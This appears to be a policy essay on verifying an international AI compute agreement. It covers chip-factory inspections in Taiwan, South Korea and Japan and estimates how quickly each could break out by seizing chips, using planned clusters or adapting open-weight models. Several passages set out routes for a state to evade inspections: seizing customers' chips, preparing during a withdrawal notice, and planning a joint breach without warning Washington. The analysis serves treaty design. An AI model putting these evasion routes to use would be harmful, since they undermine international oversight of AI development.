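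Members promise rather little. In the declaration that accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), they encourage joint work on minerals, energy, chips and AI models, and agree on the need to reduce excessive dependencies. They will "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules protecting sensitive technology. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the declaration as non-binding. It does not oblige members to supply one another or to join an embargo, and it sets no limit on AI.

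Taiwan hasn't signed the declaration, but it endorsed its aims in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026, and American officials have hinted that it may sign later, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises the declaration's vague commitments and unclear rules for choosing members, and notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands came only as guests. Without the home countries of TSMC and ASML as full participants, the group could hardly run an embargo on AI chips, though officials who meet regularly about supply chains would find it easier to arrange one.

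### Inspectors in the factories

An AI agreement would probably need the three states' factories even without an embargo. There are thousands of data centres, and some could be secret, but almost every advanced AI chip passes through a few fabs, memory plants and packaging lines in East Asia. The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore have inspectors track new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a monitored data centre, since a chip that left the factory unrecorded would be small enough to post.

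Inspectors would keep accounts much as they do for uranium:

Missing chips = chips started − chips shipped − chips still in process − failed chips that inspectors have seen

Suppose a packaging line receives dies and memory for 100,000 Rubins. It ships 93,000, has 4,000 in process and can show 2,500 failed units, which leaves 500 unaccounted for. Those 500 are only half a per cent of the total, but they have the computing power of 2,000 H100s and could exceed the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. The accounts would therefore have to be almost perfect, which is more realistic for chips than for uranium, because inspectors can give each chip a serial number, while a plant that handles uranium as gas or powder always has some measurement error.

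Taiwan would have to open up the most to inspectors, who would need access to TSMC's fabs and packaging lines, the test companies and the server plants. There they would learn yields and customers' orders, which TSMC guards closely. In South Korea they would count HBM stacks, which would help check Taiwan's figures because each Rubin needs eight. They would also watch Samsung's foundry, which could otherwise make AI chips for domestic use. Japan has few AI chips to count but could help find undeclared factories. A secret fab would need coater-developers, so inspectors could use Tokyo Electron's delivery records to decide where to look. They would also have to monitor Rapidus once it can make AI dies.

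The companies would resist inspections, especially if the inspectors included Chinese or American engineers who might later work for a rival. Cameras and sealed counters could replace some visits, but they would give a dishonest government more chances to tamper.

In exchange, the three could ask for guaranteed access to approved AI models, a share of the permitted chips or seats on the body that runs the agreement. They would have a good case, because an agreement without TSMC's records would have to rely on searching for data centres. They could also provide the agreement's main penalty by halting chip deliveries to any member in breach. This would work best against a state that needed many more chips, and less well if the agreement had already cut demand for AI chips.

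Taiwan's political status complicates the bargain. China would probably refuse to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state, and without Taiwan the factory accounts would miss most of the world's AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with the same problem. Taiwan has had no seat there since the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could put inspectors in TSMC's fabs, though Taiwan would then have obligations under the agreement without a vote.

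Factory accounts would also omit chips sold before the accounts began. Inspectors would have to find those chips in data centres and warehouses using only sales records.

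## How long a breakout might take

The faster a state could use hidden or seized chips, the sooner inspectors would have to find them. Taiwan could probably finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 7 to 17 months if it seized its foreign customers' chips, but would need nearly two years at best with the chips already running there. South Korea and Japan would each need roughly one to two years today. Once their planned national clusters are running, either could do it in three to eight months.

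### How much compute a frontier model takes

The figure of 4 × 10²⁷ operations for today's largest training runs is extrapolated from Grok 4, still the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to sixfold a year (90% range). Seventeen months of such growth from Grok 4 would bring the largest runs to between 3.6 × 10²⁷ and 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations, so 4 × 10²⁷ is near the bottom of the range.

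The estimate for this year's largest runs could still be too high. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's frontier runs at only 3 × 10²⁶, using a trend line through twelve models since 2012. That figure is probably too low, because Grok 4 took more compute a year earlier. But growth isn't always smooth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although the total including experiments probably rose. The estimates below therefore use two frontier targets, 5 × 10²⁶ (the largest known run) and 4 × 10²⁷ (the probable size of the largest runs now).

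### The waits

The training times so far assume that chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main training stage at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly because the H800s they count have slower memory and links than H100s. A new national team with better hardware might reach 40% or only half that. Each range below therefore runs from the training time at 40% utilisation to the time at 20%, which is twice as long.

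According to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around 4 months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site is 12 months. Most projects are slower. A reasonable range is 4 to 12 months for a 110-megawatt site if the government takes over a factory's power connection, and 12 to 24 months for a gigawatt site.

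A site of 110 megawatts is no longer unusual. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. They average just under 200,000 each, nearly twice the size of the hypothetical breakout fleet. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at 130 to 180 megawatts and $3–5 billion. Its power figure is higher than 110 megawatts mainly because newer chips do more work per watt, so a fleet of B300s needs fewer GPUs to match 100,000 H100s.

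The time needed to assemble a team is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has measured it. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, 3 to 6 months seems reasonable for South Korea, where several intact teams have trained models from scratch, and 6 to 12 months for Japan. Taiwan's teams have mostly adapted foreign models, so 6 to 15 months is more realistic.

### Estimates for each state

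The first table gives the breakout formula's results, in months, for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. For the planned clusters, the count starts when the government decides to break out and assumes the cluster is already running.

| State and hardware | H100-equivalents | Chips | Site | Team | Training | Breakout time | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Foxconn's running cluster | 4,500–6,300 | 0 | 0 | 6–15 | 15–42 | 21–57 | Team |
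| Taiwan, public computing planned for 2029 | 20,000–28,000 | 0 | 0 | 6–15 | 3–10 | 9–25 | Team |
| Taiwan, seized chips | 100,000 | 0–2 | 4–12 | 6–15 | 1–2 | 7–17 | Team, then site |
| South Korea, Blackwells counted in July 2026 | 12,500 | 0 | 0 | 3–6 | 8–15 | 11–21 | Team |
| South Korea, frontier project, from about the end of 2027 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 3–8 | Team |
| Japan, SoftBank's GPUs | 13,700 | 0 | 0 | 6–12 | 7–14 | 13–26 | Team |
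| Japan, Noetra, from June 2028 | 110,000 | 0 | 0 | 3–6 | 1–2 | 4–8 | Team |

In the row for seized chips, Taiwan needs up to two months to mount the chips in servers, at least four months to prepare a site and at least six months to assemble a team. It can do all three at once. In the best case, a breakout takes seven months, with six to assemble the team and one for training. In the worst case, it takes seventeen months, with fifteen to assemble the team and two for training.

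Seizing chips moves Taiwan from the slowest of the three states to the fastest, at least until South Korea's new cluster opens. On the chips already running in each country, the training run takes longer than any of the waits, so more chips would make a breakout much faster.

Several of these runs are also longer than a commercial developer would choose. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. This would matter less if an agreement stopped progress elsewhere, but a government trying to finish before sanctions took hold would still prefer a shorter run.

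South Korea and Japan could shorten a breakout by seizing chips from American cloud companies' data centres. There is no public count of the chips at any one site. If Japan found 50,000 H100-equivalents in one place, training would take 2 to 4 months and the whole breakout 8 to 16 months.

The second table varies the target. For the lowest target, it uses chips that are already running. For the others, it uses seized chips in Taiwan and the planned clusters in South Korea and Japan.

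| Target, in operations | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1–4 months | Days to a month | Days to a month |
| 10²⁶ | 7–17 months | 3–8 months | 4–8 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known run | 11–25 months | 13–27 months | 7–15 months |
| 4 × 10²⁷, roughly today's largest | 16–32 months | Over 3 years | 14–28 months |

For the last row, Taiwan would need about a million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt site. The site would take 12 to 24 months and training another 4 to 8, so the longest wait would be for electricity rather than for the team. Japan's figure assumes that Noetra can train reliably in 8-bit arithmetic. South Korea's new cluster is too small at any precision. If companies there receive all 260,000 promised Blackwells and the government can connect them, the training time would fall to 6 to 12 months, but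 ordinary links between cities would probably slow training considerably.

A withdrawal clause could let a state legally do some of the preparation for a breakout. Finke recommends that an agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, to give the members enough time to stay ahead. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build. But if Taiwan gave notice, spent the four months preparing a site and hiring, and seized the chips on the last day, it would need only another 3 to 13 months. Inspectors should probably treat a government's notice as the start of its breakout.

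### Starting from an open-weight model

A breakout team could start with an open-weight model that is already trained. In October 2026, the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a treaty halted frontier AI development today, a team that had downloaded such a model would start about half a year behind the best closed models, at least on those tasks.

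Foxconn's cluster in Taiwan could add 10²⁵ operations of training, a tenth of the hypothetical run, to an existing model in about six weeks to four months. Assembling a team to adapt a model might take 3 to 6 months instead of 6 to 15, so Taiwan could finish in roughly 5 to 10 months without seizing chips or building anything. The same training would take three to seven weeks on South Korea's Blackwells.

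Much of the useful extra training would be reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because the model spends most of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation, which would stretch the work on Foxconn's cluster to between three months and well over a year. Reinforcement learning also improves some skills much more than others. A government might use it to make a model better at programming or hacking, but would probably need a larger run to give the model broader knowledge.

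*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that security agencies may press developers to stop releasing open models once those models become dangerous enough. Future breakout teams would then have to start from the open models already released.

### Lower targets and cheaper methods

Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, all three states could break out with chips they already have. Training would take as long as the added training described above, but the team would have to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI puts two well-known 2024 models, Llama-3 70B and the Chinese model Yi Lightning, just under that level, so developers have published a good deal about how to reach it.

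Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has historically improved two- to sixfold a year, though experts disagree about how long this can last. If that pace has held since July 2025, matching Grok 4 would now take between 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶. The hypothetical run of 10²⁶ would then produce a model about as good as Grok 4, provided the team knew the best current methods. Leading developers keep many of those methods secret, so a national team would probably get only part of the gain.

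The effect grows the longer an agreement lasts. If efficiency only doubled each year, after three years a team could match today's largest runs with an eighth of the compute, or 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate for Japan would drop from 14–28 months to 7–15 months with no new chips. Finke similarly argues that better data and algorithms keep improving models even when a compute limit stays fixed. An agreement could slow this by restricting research on training methods, but such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

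### Compute for experiments

The tables cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Because the companies mostly pay for chips by the hour, these shares are also a rough guide to chip time. If Taiwan's breakout team needed as much additional computing per final run as these companies, its one or two months on 100,000 H100-equivalents would become 4 to 20 months.

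That is probably too pessimistic, since a follower can copy what already works. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Unlike both companies, a breakout team needs only one good model, so it can skip research meant for later products.

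A team could also run experiments while it waited for its main site. In six months, Taiwan's known clusters, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, could provide nearly two-thirds of the chip time that the final run on seized chips would need. Today, South Korea and Japan would have to use the same chips for experiments and the final run, so experiments would delay the run. If experiments took as much chip time as the final run, South Korea's estimate would rise from 11–21 months to about 18–36 months.

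A breakout doesn't require the budget of an American lab. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in the year to mid-2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 12,300 H100s for a year, which is almost exactly the capacity of the Blackwells that Air Street Press counted in South Korea. Z.ai has probably spent much more since then, so that budget alone didn't produce its GLM-5.3 model.

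### Gan's model of catching up

The estimates so far measure the time to a fixed amount of computation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead models how long a country that is behind in AI research would take to catch a leader that had paused. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress has two parts:

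Follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion fades with it, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If that research moves at a constant speed a, then

Catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap ÷ a)

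Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. For both numbers to hold, 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from diffusion. In another case, the follower has as much compute as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because both countries have more compute than the leader had when it did the same work.

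In Gan's model, an agreement also becomes easier to break as it ages, because compute keeps growing during the pause even though the visible gap in capability stays the same. A follower that secretly starts after one year catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The estimates for South Korea show the same effect without any of Gan's assumptions. One planned cluster would cut the country's breakout time from 11–21 months to 3–8 months.

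Neither 12 nor 4.4 months is a forecast for Seoul or Tokyo. Gan says the baseline numbers "are not estimates of national capabilities", and the 12-month catch-up is an input to the model. The follower in the model also starts just short of AI that can automate its own development, and the three states' own AI models are probably further back.

The hardware assumptions fit even less well. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and these three states receive compute in large, irregular deliveries that Washington could stop. Gan also assumes that the follower already has a research programme running, whereas Taiwan would first have to find a site and a team. An agreement accompanied by good security at American labs might cut off much of the diffusion the follower depends on.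 In the baseline model, halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time.

### A joint programme

The three states could each supply some of what the others lack. Taiwan could seize finished chips and fly them to a powered site in Japan, where experienced South Korean engineers would train the model. KDDI's data centre at Sakai could power about 50,000 H100-equivalents of B300s. These would take up roughly 280 racks, which would fill four large cargo planes. If the South Korean team needed 3 to 6 months to prepare and 2 to 4 months to train the model, the joint breakout would take 5 to 10 months, compared with 7 to 17 for Taiwan alone and much longer for South Korea or Japan alone with today's chips.

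The gain would be larger for production after the seizure, because South Korean memory and Japanese materials would keep TSMC's packaging lines running. The partners would soon have far more chips than they could power. A frontier-sized training run would still need a gigawatt site, and Donghae, the best candidate, isn't due to open until 2029.

Even working together, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would depend on outside suppliers and protection, and none of them has people who have recently trained a frontier model at home. The three governments would have to plan the breach together without anyone warning Washington, and a few months of negotiation would use up most of the time saved by cooperating.

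Abecassis and colleagues propose a legal partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with useful AI resources. They argue that pooling suits training in particular, because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it. Their partnership could also help with recruitment, which a purely industrial alliance would not. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That is encouraging for a wide partnership, but it doesn't show how many would move to Seoul or Tokyo, or would stay after a breach.

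The other is a shared budget. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Japan may spend up to $6.1 billion on FRONTia, and South Korea plans to put $3.5 billion into its frontier project. Together, this public money would cover nearly all of the 2027 cluster but less than half of the 2028 one. The cost projections may be too low, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

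Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partners would need much more investment to keep up with an advancing frontier. An agreement that halted the frontier would remove that problem, so their plan would work best under such an agreement, which is also when a breakout would matter most. If the partners already had a legal joint cluster with a permanent team, they would need only a training run to breach the agreement. But the staff would come from many countries, so a breach would be difficult to hide from all of them.

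### Two readings

These estimates could reassure someone who wants an AI agreement to last. Without a seizure, Taiwan needs at least 21 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and South Korea and Japan need about a year or more. The latter two are waiting for Nvidia chips that Washington could block. In the 1970s, American pressure made South Korea cancel its nuclear reprocessing plant in just over a year.

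The other rows of the same tables support the pessimistic reading. Taiwan could finish in seven months with chips already on the island, and by mid-2028 South Korea and Japan could each have a cluster that could finish in only a few months. They could build those clusters openly, for commercial reasons, before any agreement existed. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, either country could pass it within days.

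The two readings differ on whether a government can control the AI hardware on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that hosting an activity doesn't guarantee control of it. This supports the optimists' view of the factories, which can't keep producing for long without foreign suppliers. But Taiwan would need only a day or two of the factories' output for a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The government would then have to hold one data centre and keep a few hundred people working for several months, which seems well within its power. The optimists have a much stronger case about a training run at today's frontier, which would require the government to build a gigawatt site and withstand foreign pressure for 16 months or more.
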